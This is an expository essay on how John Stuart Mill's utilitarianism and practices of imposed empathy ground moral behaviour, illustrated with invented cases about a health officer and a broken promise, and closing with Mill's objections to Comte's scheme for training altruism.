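# Mill's Utilitarianism and Imposed Empathy as Bases for Moral Behaviour

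## Two ways to ground moral behaviour

Utilitarianism is the view that conduct is right or wrong according to its effect on the total welfare of everyone it affects, with each person counting equally. Its best-known defender is the British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), whose *Utilitarianism* appeared in 1861. Another view is that people treat one another decently mostly because they feel empathy for one another, so improving behaviour means increasing empathy. Parents try to do this when they ask a child who has shoved someone how it would feel to be shoved. Some prisons use training courses, and a few philosophers have proposed using drugs.

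### Ana and the vaccine

Utilitarianism and imposed empathy can lead to different choices, as an invented case shows. A health officer has money for one more item in this year's budget. She can pay for an operation on Ana, a child she has met, who will certainly die without it and certainly live with it. Or she can vaccinate 50,000 children against a disease that each would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from.

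On average the vaccine prevents 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 deaths. Luck could change the number, though probably not by enough to matter. If the children's risks are independent, the vaccine has about a 0.7 per cent chance of saving nobody and about a 96 per cent chance of saving at least two.

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, and reasoning in terms of welfare settles the officer's problem quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the procedure of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian in whose tradition Mill grew up. One lists the pleasures and pains that each option would bring to each person, allows for their intensity and duration, and picks the option with the highest net total. If the other children have about as much good life ahead of them as Ana has, five lives outweigh one. The sum includes the grief of Ana's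 parents, but also that of roughly five other families who don't yet know they are involved. It makes no difference that the officer has met Ana, except that the officer's own distress adds a small amount to the sum. The answer is fairly robust, since the vaccine would still be the better option at a risk of 1 in 40,000 per child, and the two options would be equal only at 1 in 50,000.

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Mill called it happiness, and the same encyclopedia entry describes three accounts of happiness in his work that are hard to reconcile: pleasure, the satisfaction of desire, and the exercise of a person's higher capacities. Ana's case does not depend on which account is right, because a child who dies loses all three.

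Empathy favours Ana, because the officer has seen her face and can imagine her fear. The officer can't picture any particular child whom the vaccine would save. Each of the 50,000 is a healthy child with a 99.99 per cent chance of escaping the disease anyway, and no one will learn which of them the vaccine saved. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept the psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at a time. They add that we empathise most readily with people we know or can see, and suggest that this tendency evolved because caring about one's own group was advantageous, while strangers might be treacherous. Psychologists have tried to measure how strongly a single known victim affects people, with mixed results.

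Something like this effect has shaped health policy, whatever its size in the laboratory. In 1986 the medical ethicist Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the demand that we save people in immediate danger of death, which he thought could grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational". *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, an analysis of how a British health body appraises specialised treatments, quotes him and describes how officials in Oregon ranked health services by cost-effectiveness alone. They then had to reorder the list substantially because policy-makers and the public wanted potentially life-saving treatments, such as appendectomies, placed above more cost-effective ones.

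Some philosophers, though, defend voting for Ana on principle rather than from feeling. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, discusses Norman Daniels's example of five tablets and six people. Alice will die unless she gets all five. The other five people each face a 1 in 5 chance of dying, which one tablet each would remove. Either way the tablets save one life on average, but Daniels thinks we have the stronger obligation to Alice, because she is worse off than any of the others. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, reaches a similar verdict without appealing to feelings, by comparing chances of survival to pairs of shoes, where the first pair is worth far more to its owner than the eleventh. Raising one trapped miner from no chance to near certainty then does more moral good than raising a hundred safer miners' chances by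 one percentage point each.

This helps Ana less than it first appears to. Daniels's example and the mine both set one expected death against one, while the officer faces five against one. Stefánsson also allows that chances may become more valuable again when a person is very close to certain survival, as the 50,000 children are.

Kelleher also considers an argument for the vaccine, taken from Tony Hope. A miner is trapped, and the larger the rescue party, the smaller the risk to each rescuer. With 100,000 rescuers, each faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which many people would gladly accept to save a life, but about ten of them will die. Hope concludes that because each person's risk is so small, we overlook that the rescue loses more lives than it saves. Kelleher finds gaps in the analogy. For instance, the rescuers take on a new risk, whereas an officer who pays for Ana's operation leaves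 the other children at the risk they already had. Kelleher still agrees that tiny individual risks do not weaken the case for prevention. Ana's defenders are left with the claim that one person's desperate need can outweigh several deaths in a large group whose members each face a small risk. That dispute is about aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement.

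### What makes an act right, and what makes people do it

The officer's choice raises three questions that are easy to confuse. What makes one of the options right? What will motivate her to choose it? And if her motives are poor, who is allowed to try to change them?

A standard of right determines whether an act is right or wrong, whatever the agent was thinking or feeling. A motive is what moves a person to act. Mill insisted on keeping the two separate. Critics had complained that utilitarianism is too demanding because nobody can think about the general good all day. Mill replied that they had confused the rule of action with the motive for it. He held that "ninety-nine hundredths of all our actions" come from motives other than duty, and that this is proper as long as the actions do not violate duty. He gave the example of a man who saves another from drowning in the hope of a reward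 and still does the right thing.

Suppose one officer funds the vaccine because it will look good when she applies for promotion, and another pays for Ana's operation out of tenderness. By the utilitarian standard, only the first acts rightly. Most people would still prefer the second as a neighbour, and a utilitarian can agree, because judging a person is different from judging an act. Blaming someone is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill points out that blaming is itself an act with consequences, so it can be wrong to blame someone for a wrong act.

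A utilitarian therefore need not want people to reason like utilitarians. Henry Sidgwick later said that the theory supplies a standard, not necessarily a method of deciding. Working out consequences takes time, and people who try it make mistakes, often in their own favour. Habit, affection or a simple rule may bring them closer to the best result than calculation would.

But people also need a motive to obey a moral standard. Mill called such a motive a sanction, which is external if it comes from other people's approval, blame or punishment and internal if it comes from conscience. Empathy is an obvious candidate for strengthening internal sanctions, but using it this way makes it pressing to ask who may shape people's motives. Everyone might agree that the vaccine is the right choice, and that a little more feeling for distant children would lead the officer to make it, without agreeing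 that her employer may put something in her coffee to increase her empathy.

### Empathy and concern

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". David Hume and Adam Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, used "sympathy" for everything we now call either empathy or sympathy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* counts at least four meanings of the word in Hume alone. Much of the disagreement about whether empathy is good for morality arises because people mean different things by "empathy".

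Affective empathy is feeling what one takes another person to be feeling, a definition taken almost word for word from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. The officer has it if she feels a sudden fear as Ana describes the hospital. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels without necessarily sharing it. The officer has this if she reads the file and works out that Ana must be frightened, but feels little herself. Concern, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, is caring about another's welfare, with or without sharing the feeling. Persson and Savulescu define it more precisely as a desire that things go well for others for their own sake.

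Cognitive empathy, shared feeling and concern can occur separately. Bloom remarks that con men and torturers are often good at cognitive empathy, which is how they know their victims' weaknesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern, without any shared feeling. Shared feeling can also occur without concern. Sometimes another's suffering just makes the onlooker feel bad, which psychologists call personal distress, and the easiest way to relieve it is to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entertains a reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan in which the priest and the Levite crossed the road because the sight of the beaten traveller overwhelmed them, not because they were uncaring.

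Children acquire these capacities at different ages, which is further reason to treat them as distinct. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read describe the sequence in *The Nature of Empathy*. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, though they probably do not understand that the distress belongs to someone else. In the second year, children begin to tell their own distress from another's and show the first signs of concern. Concern keeps maturing for much longer because it requires controlling one's own distress, and the part of the brain most responsible for that control is still developing in early adulthood.

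In ordinary life, the strands of empathy are harder to separate. At the funeral of a friend's child, a mourner may within a minute catch the general sadness, imagine what the parents are going through, feel sorry for them and wish to be somewhere else.

The officer cannot feel what 50,000 children feel, and they are not feeling anything relevant anyway, but she can be concerned for them. Bloom stresses that it sounds odd to speak of empathy for millions of malaria victims but natural to speak of concern for them. Persson and Savulescu doubt that concern avoids empathy's biases so easily. Concern is also stronger for people who are near, familiar or singled out by name, and they take this as a sign that concern gets its force from empathy. (By empathy they mean imagining what another person feels, while Bloom and Prinz mean actually feeling it.) If they are right, anyone who wants concern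 without empathy may end up with little concern.

### Imposed empathy

Imposed empathy refers to practices and proposals in which some people deliberately produce empathy or concern in others through pressure, training or biological means. It is not an established theory, and it has no founding text or school of defenders. The practices and proposals differ morally mainly in how much choice they leave the people subjected to them.

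| Form | What someone does | What the person on the receiving end can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Parents and teachers encourage a child to notice and mind how others feel | Question the lesson later, and drop it |
| Social pressure | Colleagues, neighbours or a movement reward displays of feeling and shame those who show none | Refuse, and live with the disapproval |
| Conditional treatment | A court or prison offers a benefit, such as earlier release, for completing a programme | Refuse, and lose the benefit |
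| Compulsory drugs | A state gives people a substance meant to make them care more | Nothing lawful |

The order is rough. A small child has no say in how its parents raise it, and upbringing belongs at the mild end only because the adult can later reject the lesson. Severe shunning may leave a person less real choice than a prison course that takes two months off a sentence. The degree of imposition also doesn't depend on the means used. An officer who takes a drug to become kinder imposes nothing on anyone, but compulsory moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection to improve people's motives whether or not they agree, is at the far end of the scale.

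A utilitarian judges each form on the scale by its effect on welfare and could in principle accept any of them, so the scale does not separate utilitarians from everyone else. Mill himself looked to education and public opinion to make people care about the general good.

### Rivals or partners

Welfare and empathy compete when each is treated as the standard for what people should do. The philosopher Michael Slote treats empathy as that standard. In his account, an act is right or wrong according to whether it expresses empathic concern for others, so the standard for judging an act is nearly the same as the motive for doing it. Slote knows that empathy favours people close at hand and does not want to correct this, because he thinks we owe more to the child in front of us than to people further off. An officer who followed him would presumably operate on Ana, and it is hard to see how the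 five other children would be considered. Daniel Batson, a psychologist who has spent decades testing whether empathy produces real altruism, takes a different view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy, he separates altruistic motives, which aim at a particular person's good, from moral ones, which aim at justice and fairness, and he found that altruistic motives can lead people to act against moral ones.

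The two can also work together, with welfare supplying the standard and empathy some of the motive. Hume had already seen the need for something like this. He noticed that sympathy fades with distance while our moral approval does not, so moral judgement has to correct for the judge's position. Prinz would rather be rid of empathy altogether, and Bloom thinks we are on balance better off without it. Persson and Savulescu want to keep it and have reason direct it, which they think is possible because we partly control what we imagine. Applied to the officer, their advice for large numbers is to pick any one of the 50,000 children and imagine that child dying of the disease. She should then remind herself that each death the vaccine prevents would be just as real, and that her concern ought to grow in proportion. They expect this to strengthen her concern for the group considerably, though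 hardly to the level it should ideally reach.

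## Mill's standard of right and the motives behind it

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill defended total happiness as the standard for judging acts and appealed to feeling to explain why anybody would care enough about other people's happiness to live by that standard. The work appeared as three articles in *Fraser's Magazine*, a periodical for educated readers rather than philosophers, and became a short book in 1863. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes it as an attempt to make utilitarian ideas popular in influential circles. Since its publication, scholars have disputed the meaning of individual phrases in it.

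### The greatest happiness principle

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill holds that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong so far as they tend to cause unhappiness. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain. A person choosing between her own happiness and someone else's must be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator". He extends this, as far as possible, to every creature that can feel. Sacrifice therefore has no value in itself. Mill honours people who give up their own happiness to increase other people's, but thinks anyone who does it for another purpose deserves no more admiration than a hermit on a pillar.

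The word "tend" presumably refers to likelihood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plausible to read Mill as saying that the best act is the one with the most expected happiness, the amount multiplied by its probability. Suppose one act has a 9 in 10 chance of producing 10 units of happiness and another has an even chance of producing 30. The safer act scores 9 and the riskier one 15, so the riskier act is better even though it produces none half the time. "In proportion" is harder to interpret. It suggests that rightness comes in degrees, and Mill does not say in this sentence that only the best available act is right.

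Mill also denied that pleasures differ only in amount. If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one of them, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, he counts it as higher in quality. By this test he ranks the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination above those of the body. Critics soon asked how, if pleasure is the only good, one pleasure could be better than another without being more pleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill, the philosopher T. H. Green noticed that Mill explains the preference by people's sense of dignity. This suggests that they enjoy the higher activities because they think them valuable, and not the other way round. Mill did not think the standard of right depended on the ranking, because a noble character would make other people happier even if it did nothing for its owner's happiness.

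### Judging the act and judging the person

Mill held that a man's motive counts only in judging the man himself. Besides his example of the man who rescues someone for a reward, he gave that of a man who betrays a friend who trusts him. This man does wrong, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

Critics complained that this made utilitarians cold. Mill replied that no moral standard makes an act right because a kind or brave person did it, and that utilitarians can also value kindness and courage. But he added that they refuse to call any disposition good if it mainly tends to produce bad conduct. On this view, a tender heart is a good quality in the health officer only if it mostly leads her to act well over her career. Mill also admitted that some utilitarians had trained their moral feelings but neglected their sympathies, and so undervalued much of what makes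 people lovable.

Mill did not expect most people to think about society as a whole. Good acts usually benefit particular people, and it is enough to consider those people while not violating anyone else's rights. Mill guessed that about one person in a thousand regularly has the power to do good on a large scale and so needs to consider the general good. The health officer is such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this exception may apply to far more people now than in 1861, because relief agencies let anyone with a little spare money help distant strangers cheaply. Ordinary people today may therefore have to do far more to meet Mill's standard than he thought.

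### Secondary principles

For ordinary decisions, Mill relied on secondary principles, the everyday moral rules that he justified by their usefulness. His fullest example in the second chapter is truthfulness. A lie often gets someone out of a momentary difficulty, but it also weakens the liar's own feeling for truth and other people's ability to rely on what anyone says. Mill thought that almost everything good in social life depends on that reliance, so a convenient lie usually does more harm than good. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when only a lie would work and it would save someone from great and undeserved harm. He wanted people to state the limits of such exceptions openly so that the exceptions would not spread.

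The rules can be improved, and Mill thought those of his own day needed much improvement. But he did not think people should skip them and test each act directly against the greatest happiness principle. Scholars disagree about exactly when a person may apply that principle directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mill as saying that we need to appeal to it "only in these cases of conflict between secondary principles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes him to allow it also when following a rule would clearly have much worse results than breaking it.

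Mill wanted people to feel these rules as well as know them. In 1833 he wrote that a man is not really virtuous unless the thought of certain acts is too painful to dwell on. In *A System of Logic* he accepted that such feelings will sometimes lead people to act in ways that produce less happiness in the particular case, but he thought there would be more happiness on the whole if people had them.

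### One broken promise, three readings

Mill never gave one clear test of when an act is wrong, and scholars have found at least three in his writings. An invented case shows how they differ. Ruth has borrowed £200 from her well-off neighbour, Mr Hale, and promised to repay him on Friday. On Friday she learns that the boiler of a family down the road has broken in a cold week. If we could measure happiness in units, repaying Mr Hale would produce 10. Giving the money to the family would produce 18 for them, but Mr Hale's annoyance and the lost trust between neighbours would subtract 5, leaving 13.

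An act utilitarian holds that an act is right if its consequences for the general happiness are at least as good as those of any alternative. On this view, Ruth should give the money away because thirteen is more than ten, and keeping her promise would be wrong. Taken at face value, the greatest happiness principle supports reading Mill as an act utilitarian. So does an 1872 letter to the logician John Venn, in which Mill wrote that the right way to test an act is by the consequences of that particular act. He added that asking what would happen if everyone did the same is usually just our only means of discovering those consequences. Jacobson (2008), in *Utilitarianism without Consequentialism*, calls the act-utilitarian reading the standard interpretation, though he rejects it.

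A rule utilitarian calls an act right if it follows the rule whose general acceptance would do most for happiness. If everybody accepted a rule of breaking promises whenever they expected slightly more good to come of it, Mr Hale could not count on any borrower and would probably stop lending. A stricter rule, with exceptions only for emergencies graver than a cold house, would do better, so Ruth must repay him. Rule utilitarians can cite Mill's second definition of the moral standard, as "the rules and precepts for human conduct" that would bring about the happiest existence for all if people observed them. He also wrote that we should abstain from some acts, even when they would do good in the particular case, because acts of that class would do harm if people generally practised them.

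Mill tried to reach the stricter verdict by counting consequences more carefully. William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher who thought the basic rules of morality were self-evident, had objected that utilitarians must sometimes permit murder. Mill answered that if a hundred breaches of a rule do a certain harm, each breach is responsible for a hundredth of it. Suppose a hundred defaults like Ruth's would end lending in the district, causing 1,000 units of harm. Her share is 10, so her total drops from 13 to 3, and repaying becomes the better choice. But the case already included every harm from breaking the promise, so adding this share changes the example instead of answering it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same objection to Mill's original version. A hundredth is also only an average, since one more default might do almost no damage or might be the one that makes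 people stop lending.

The third test comes from the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says that we call an act wrong only if we mean that whoever does it "ought to be punished in some way or other", whether by law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. If we add that punishment is justified when it serves the general happiness, we get sanction utilitarianism, which holds that an act is wrong if and only if it would be best to punish or blame it. Whether Ruth did wrong then depends on what blame would achieve. Suppose that remorse would do her 1 unit of harm but make her a more reliable borrower, a benefit of 4 units. Then she did wrong, although her act had the best consequences. If she is already so scrupulous that remorse would only make her ill, the same act is not wrong.

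Although that looks odd, the sanction reading has the advantage of allowing some good acts to go beyond duty. Suppose Ruth repays Mr Hale and could also give the family £200 from her savings. If the gift would do the most good, an act utilitarian must say that she does wrong by not making it. Most people would call the gift generous and beyond her duty. A sanction utilitarian can agree, since blaming people for failing to be that generous would probably do more harm than good. The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain similarly observed that Jeremy Bentham wrote many useful books, though no one supposed he was morally obliged to.

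The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the sanction reading is inconsistent, because blaming Ruth is itself an act. Under the sanction test, we decide whether Mr Hale is right to blame her by asking whether it would be best to blame him if he failed to, then whether it would be best to blame anyone who failed to blame him, and so on without end. We can avoid this regress only by judging Mr Hale's act directly by its results, but then it is unclear why we should not judge Ruth's the same way.

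Another difficulty is Mill's comparison of a duty to a debt, which others may demand from a person. He says that even when they have good reasons not to demand it, the person "would not be entitled to complain" if they did. Zimmerman, in *Bain’s Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill’s Utilitarianism* (2022), takes this to mean that an act can be wrong even when punishing it would do no good. On his account, Mill used "wrong" in two senses, for what is inadvisable and for what deserves blame. Whether someone deserves blame depends on familiar excuses, such as ignorance or coercion, which are justified by the usefulness of the whole practice of blaming. Ruth knew what she had promised and nobody forced her, so she deserves blame even if remorse would only make her ill.

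The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reaches a related compromise, reading Mill as an act utilitarian about what there is most reason to do and a rule utilitarian about what we are obliged to do. Someone who knew everything would see that giving the money away was best, but people don't know everything and are easily tempted, so Ruth's obligation is to repay. This fits more of what Mill wrote than a pure act reading does. Jacobson notes that Roger Crisp, whom he regards as perhaps the leading defender of the act reading, has to suppose that Mill was being disingenuous when he played down how much utilitarianism demands. A drawback of the compromise is that Ruth has a duty not to do what there is most reason to do, though Mill might well have accepted this. In surveying ordinary ideas of justice, he says that only a stronger obligation of justice, or misconduct by the other party,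 releases us from a promise, and on his theory of rights the family has no right to Ruth's generosity.

### What makes people obey

What Ruth was feeling when she decided does not matter on any of these readings. But Mill made the reproaches of conscience part of what "wrong" means, so he still had to show that people could feel them on behalf of the general happiness. The third chapter of *Utilitarianism* begins with a man who feels that he must not rob or murder, but asks why he must promote everyone's happiness if his own lies in something else. Mill thinks this question arises whenever someone tries to base morality on a principle, because people feel bound by the rules they grew up with before they feel bound by any principle behind them.

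Mill deals quickly with the external sanctions, which include the favour and displeasure of both God and other people. People want to be happy, so they will praise conduct that makes them happier, whatever their theory of morality. Believers in a good God will suppose that God approves of it too. Mill also mentions any sympathy or affection we have for others, which is rather odd because this is neither a reward nor a punishment.

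Mill describes conscience, the internal sanction, as "a pain, more or less intense, attendant on violation of duty". In people with a good upbringing it can be strong enough to make a serious wrong feel impossible. In practice it is mixed with love, fear, religious feeling, childhood memories and the wish to be well thought of, and Mill believes this mixture gives moral obligation its air of mystery. The force of conscience consists in "a mass of feeling which must be broken through" before a person can do wrong, and which usually returns afterwards as remorse. Ruth has this feeling as she hands over the money, and again on Saturday when she meets Mr Hale.

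*Mill on Conscience* (Reichlin, 2022) lists the sources of pleasure and pain that Bentham thought gave rules their force: the course of nature, the law, public opinion and God. In each case, people act because of the pleasure or pain they expect to follow. Mill objected in 1833 that this left out people who recoil from a crime because the very idea of committing it is painful, before they have thought about what might happen to them.

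Many of Mill's opponents believed that conscience perceives right and wrong, much as the eye perceives colour. Reichlin argues that in *Utilitarianism* Mill instead held that we use reason to judge acts by their consequences, and that conscience only motivates us to act on that judgement. On this view, a person can judge correctly and feel nothing, or feel guilty about an act that was right.

If conscience is only a feeling, a person who finds it inconvenient might try to get rid of it. Mill answers that people who believe their duties come from God manage to silence their consciences too. He concedes that only external sanctions can influence people who have no such feelings to begin with, but says this is equally true of every other moral theory.

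### Training a conscience

Mill thought moral feelings were acquired but still natural, since people also acquire speech and the skill of building cities. He admitted that, with enough outside pressure and early training, there is "hardly anything so absurd or so mischievous" that people cannot come to feel it with all the authority of conscience. He argued that if training can attach conscience to almost anything, it can attach it to the general happiness. But this also means that strong guilt is evidence of thorough training, not of a good rule. Anyone who proposes to train other people's feelings therefore needs a separate way to show that the training points in the right direction, and Mill had the greatest happiness principle for this.

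Bain had given a fuller account of the training in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), and Mill refers readers to it in a footnote to his fifth chapter. Zimmerman thinks that scholars have neglected Bain's influence on Mill. According to Bain, a small child's conscience is at first a link between forbidden acts and terror. Later the child also dreads hurting a parent it loves. Later still it may understand what a rule is for and approve of it, which adds another motive. Sympathy, love and anger are inborn, but in Bain's view they turn into a moral sense only through education under authority.

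Bain and Mill disagreed about what it is to think an act immoral. Bain thought it requires a readiness to punish, while Mill thought it is the judgement that someone ought to be punished. Zimmerman tests both accounts on examples. We think that a slaveholder who died long ago acted immorally, though it is too late for anyone to punish him, which supports Mill's account. Bain's account better fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's experiments, in which people read about a brother and sister who have sex in secret, use contraception and come to no harm. Many condemned them without being able to give a reason, and some had perhaps never asked themselves whether the pair deserved blame. Zimmerman concludes that moral condemnation requires the readiness, the judgement or both.

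Bain later criticised Mill for exaggerating the part usefulness played in the origin of moral rules. Bain held that some rules exist because no society could survive without them, but that others, especially those about sex, food and dress, come from liking and disgust, and people justify them as useful afterwards. He gave the example of white Americans who defended their antipathy to free black people as a precaution against weakening the race, and he called such excuses empty. Mill could hardly disagree, given what he had said about training, but Bain's criticism leaves him less entitled to assume that people's existing consciences are roughly utilitarian.

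### The desire for unity

Thinking about how a feeling was trained may destroy it. Mill says that wholly artificial moral associations gradually give way as people become educated enough to analyse them. Someone who learned as a child to feel guilty about working on a Sunday may lose the feeling on seeing that it came only from his parents' habits. Mill had experienced a similar loss of feeling. His father gave him a demanding education on utilitarian lines, and at twenty he fell into a long depression. He later wrote in his *Autobiography* that the habit of analysis tends to weaken associations that are merely a matter of feeling. He therefore had to explain why a conscience trained to serve the general happiness would not weaken in the same way.

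Mill replies that utilitarian morality would rest on a natural feeling, "the desire to be in unity with our fellow creatures". He argues that ordinary life keeps strengthening this desire. People nearly always think of themselves as members of some group. Equals can live together only if they treat everyone's interests as equally important, and everybody except an absolute monarch has equals. When people work together, they take on shared aims, and other people's interests feel like their own, at least for a while. Even someone without the feeling has good reason to want others to have it, so people encourage it in one another. Political reform helps by removing conflicts of interest and the legal privileges that let some people ignore the happiness of others.

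The unity Mill describes is closer to concern than to affective empathy. He expects that people with different opinions and education often cannot share each other's feelings, and may even denounce those feelings. They still need to know that they are not working against each other's real good. Like the health officer's concern, this attitude can extend to 50,000 children at once.

It is less clear whether ordinary life would produce it on that scale. Mill's argument about equals explains why we respect the interests of people who can make trouble if we don't. He admits that the relation of master and slave is different. Similarly, people can disregard distant strangers, future generations and animals for a long time without their own society collapsing, although Mill's standard counts the interests of them all.

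Mill says that the feeling is much weaker than selfishness in most people and often missing altogether. But those who have it see it as "an attribute which it would not be well for them to be without", rather than as a superstition or something society has forced on them. Mill calls this conviction the ultimate sanction of utilitarian morality. He is in effect proposing that a moral feeling survives analysis if the person who has it learns where it came from and still wants to keep it. The weakness of this test is that thorough training could also produce the wish to keep the feeling.

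### Sidgwick's objection

Sidgwick found this argument hard to follow because, he thought, Mill had failed to distinguish what sympathy does now to make people act as utilitarians, what it may do in future, and what its pleasures and pains are worth to an enlightened egoist, someone who cares only about his own happiness but calculates well. The chapter contains all three. Mill says that even now people with any social feeling cannot see everyone else as a rival, predicts that civilisation will make the feeling stronger, and appeals to people's interest in encouraging it.

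Sidgwick's main point was that sympathy works in two ways. It gives us pleasure when others do well and pain when they suffer, and an egoist should include these in his calculations. It also gives us impulses to help, which can be much stronger than the pleasure we are likely to get from helping. For example, a nurse might consider volunteering for a ward of infectious patients. Seeing them recover would add 5 units to her happiness, and the danger to her health would subtract 50. An egoist would say she should stay at home, but she may go anyway out of sympathy. Sidgwick concluded that even if average people one day felt no temptation to put their own good before the general good, this would not show that they were acting reasonably as egoists.

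He blamed the confusion on a belief that each of us desires only our own pleasure. This was probably unfair to Mill, who rejects that belief in several passages collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In one, a note to a book by his father, Mill grants that my pleasure in your happiness is a pleasure of mine but denies that I must be thinking of myself when I feel it. Reichlin regards Mill's whole account of conscience as further evidence that he had given up the belief, and thinks it should change how we read the "proof" of utilitarianism in the next chapter. If people can want the happiness of others for its own sake, Mill does not need to show that the nurse gains by going to the ward.

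The man at the start of Chapter 3 of *Utilitarianism* wants to know why he should prefer the general happiness to his own. Mill describes influences that might cause him to care about it, but if they have not worked on him, Mill has given him no reason to change his mind. The chapter is therefore better at explaining what motivates people than at persuading someone who lacks those motives.

Since Mill thinks most people now have only a weak desire for unity, its power to support morality among people generally depends heavily on his forecast that it will grow stronger. Reichlin, following an earlier article by Callcut, says that Mill's answer to the worry about analysis seems to work only for someone who shares Mill's optimism about history, and Reichlin thinks recent history justifies much less optimism. This is a serious problem for mankind at large, but less so for a person who already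 has the feeling and, after examining it, would not want to lose it.

Mill wanted laws to bring each person's interest as close as possible to the interest of all, and he wanted education and public opinion to create in everyone "an indissoluble association between his own happiness and the good of the whole". He asked readers to imagine a society that taught the feeling of unity with others as a religion, from infancy, and used all its institutions to support the teaching. He had no doubt that this would work, but, with the French philosopher Auguste Comte's scheme in mind, he feared it would work so well that it would leave too little room for freedom and individuality.

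## Comte's plan to train altruism, and Mill's objections

Comte (1798–1857) coined the word "altruism" and spent his last years designing a society that would produce it. He had made his name with the *Course on Positive Philosophy* (1830–1842), which argued that we can know only observable facts and the laws that connect them. In the *System of Positive Polity* (1851–1854) he turned this philosophy into a religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, it became customary to follow Mill in separating a "good Comte" from the Comte of the later work.

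Comte's Religion of Humanity had no God. Believers would worship the human race as a single being that included the dead and the unborn. He excluded people who had lived badly and included, at a lower rank, the animals that live and work with us. The religion's rule was to live for others. Comte thought even "love your neighbour as yourself" too selfish, because it takes self-love for granted. He wanted people to come as close as they could to not loving themselves at all, though they would never quite succeed. He also considered it immoral to eat more than health and strength required.

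### Exercise and disuse

Comte's *A General View of Positivism* (1848; new English edition 1908) explains how people were to become like this. Comte thought selfish instincts were naturally stronger because they are tied to self-preservation. But he took from biology the principle that organs grow with exercise and waste away without it, and he believed that each basic inclination had its own organ in the brain. Constant practice would therefore strengthen the social feelings, and lack of practice would weaken the selfish ones. Ordinary life already has some of this effect, because everyone around a greedy man resists him, while a kind man is encouraged. Comte wanted to speed the process up "by artificial effort".

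The training would start at home. A child's love for its parents is its first tie to the past, and love for brothers and sisters is its first tie to people of its own time. Marriage teaches complete devotion to another person, and parenthood teaches care for those who come later. Comte condemned any attempt to skip these steps and teach love of mankind directly. He also wanted to change people's reasons for looking after themselves, so that they would stay sober and wash in order to be fitter to serve others.

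This theory's claim about exercise is plausible, since people who often help others may well come to do it readily. Its claim about disuse is much weaker, particularly for the appetites Comte most wanted to weaken, since going without food, for example, makes people hungrier.

### Priests and public opinion

Mothers would educate children until the age of fourteen. Priests would then lecture them on the sciences for seven years, beginning with mathematics and ending with morals. Adults would pray for two hours a day by picturing as vividly as they could a mother, wife or daughter, who stood for the past, present and future respectively. Comte himself prayed this way to the memory of Clotilde de Vaux, whom he had loved for a year before she died. There would also be eighty-four public festivals a year.

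Comte's priests would own nothing and could neither fine nor imprison anyone. They would first reason with a wrongdoer in private. If that failed, they would rebuke him before his family and friends, then denounce him publicly in the temple, and finally excommunicate him. If the public supported them, even the richest man might have to find his own food, because nobody would work for him. Comte did not consider this tyranny, because the priests' sentence would have no force unless the public freely agreed with it, and an unjust one would discredit the priests. The state would still deal with ordinary crime. Comte thus relied on upbringing and social pressure, the milder forms of imposed empathy. But he expected his religion to spread over the whole earth, which would leave an excommunicated man nowhere else to go.

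### The only permitted motive

Mill had once exchanged friendly letters with Comte, and he thought parts of the scheme magnificent. In *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), he agreed that a religion could exist without a God and held that other religions improve as their practical results come closer to Comte's aim. But he argued that Comte completely misunderstood what a moral rule is for. Comte made the test of conduct its only permitted motive, which critics wrongly accused utilitarians of doing. He reasoned that since the good of mankind decides what is right, nobody should act for any other reason.

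That does not follow, because a baker who works to earn a living feeds the street as well as one who works for love of Humanity. Comte also argued that human life ought to be a unity, with every part of it directed to a single end, and that only the social feelings can all work toward the same end. Mill asked why anyone should want life to have a single end, and complained that Comte thought no sane person could doubt that it should.

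Mill next suggested that people might be happier overall if they pursued their own happiness within rules that protect everyone else than if they thought only of others. His example was a blockaded town, where people should live on rations cheerfully, though no one considers a siege the ideal way to live. Mill did not prove that his alternative would produce more happiness, which would have been hard to do, but he pointed out that Comte had generalised to everyone from his own single year of happiness. He also thought that enjoying oneself, short of excess, usually makes a person kinder. The only selfish desire he ruled out altogether was the love of having power over others or being above them, which one person can satisfy only at another's expense. He wanted people to form the habit of wishing to share their other pleasures.

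### What people owe and what deserves praise

Mill compared Comte to the Calvinists, for whom whatever is not a duty is a sin. Comte had taken much of his moral discipline from the Catholic Church, but he demanded that everybody be a saint. Mill thought he should also have adopted the Church's distinction between the standard that was enough for salvation and the higher one that made a saint.

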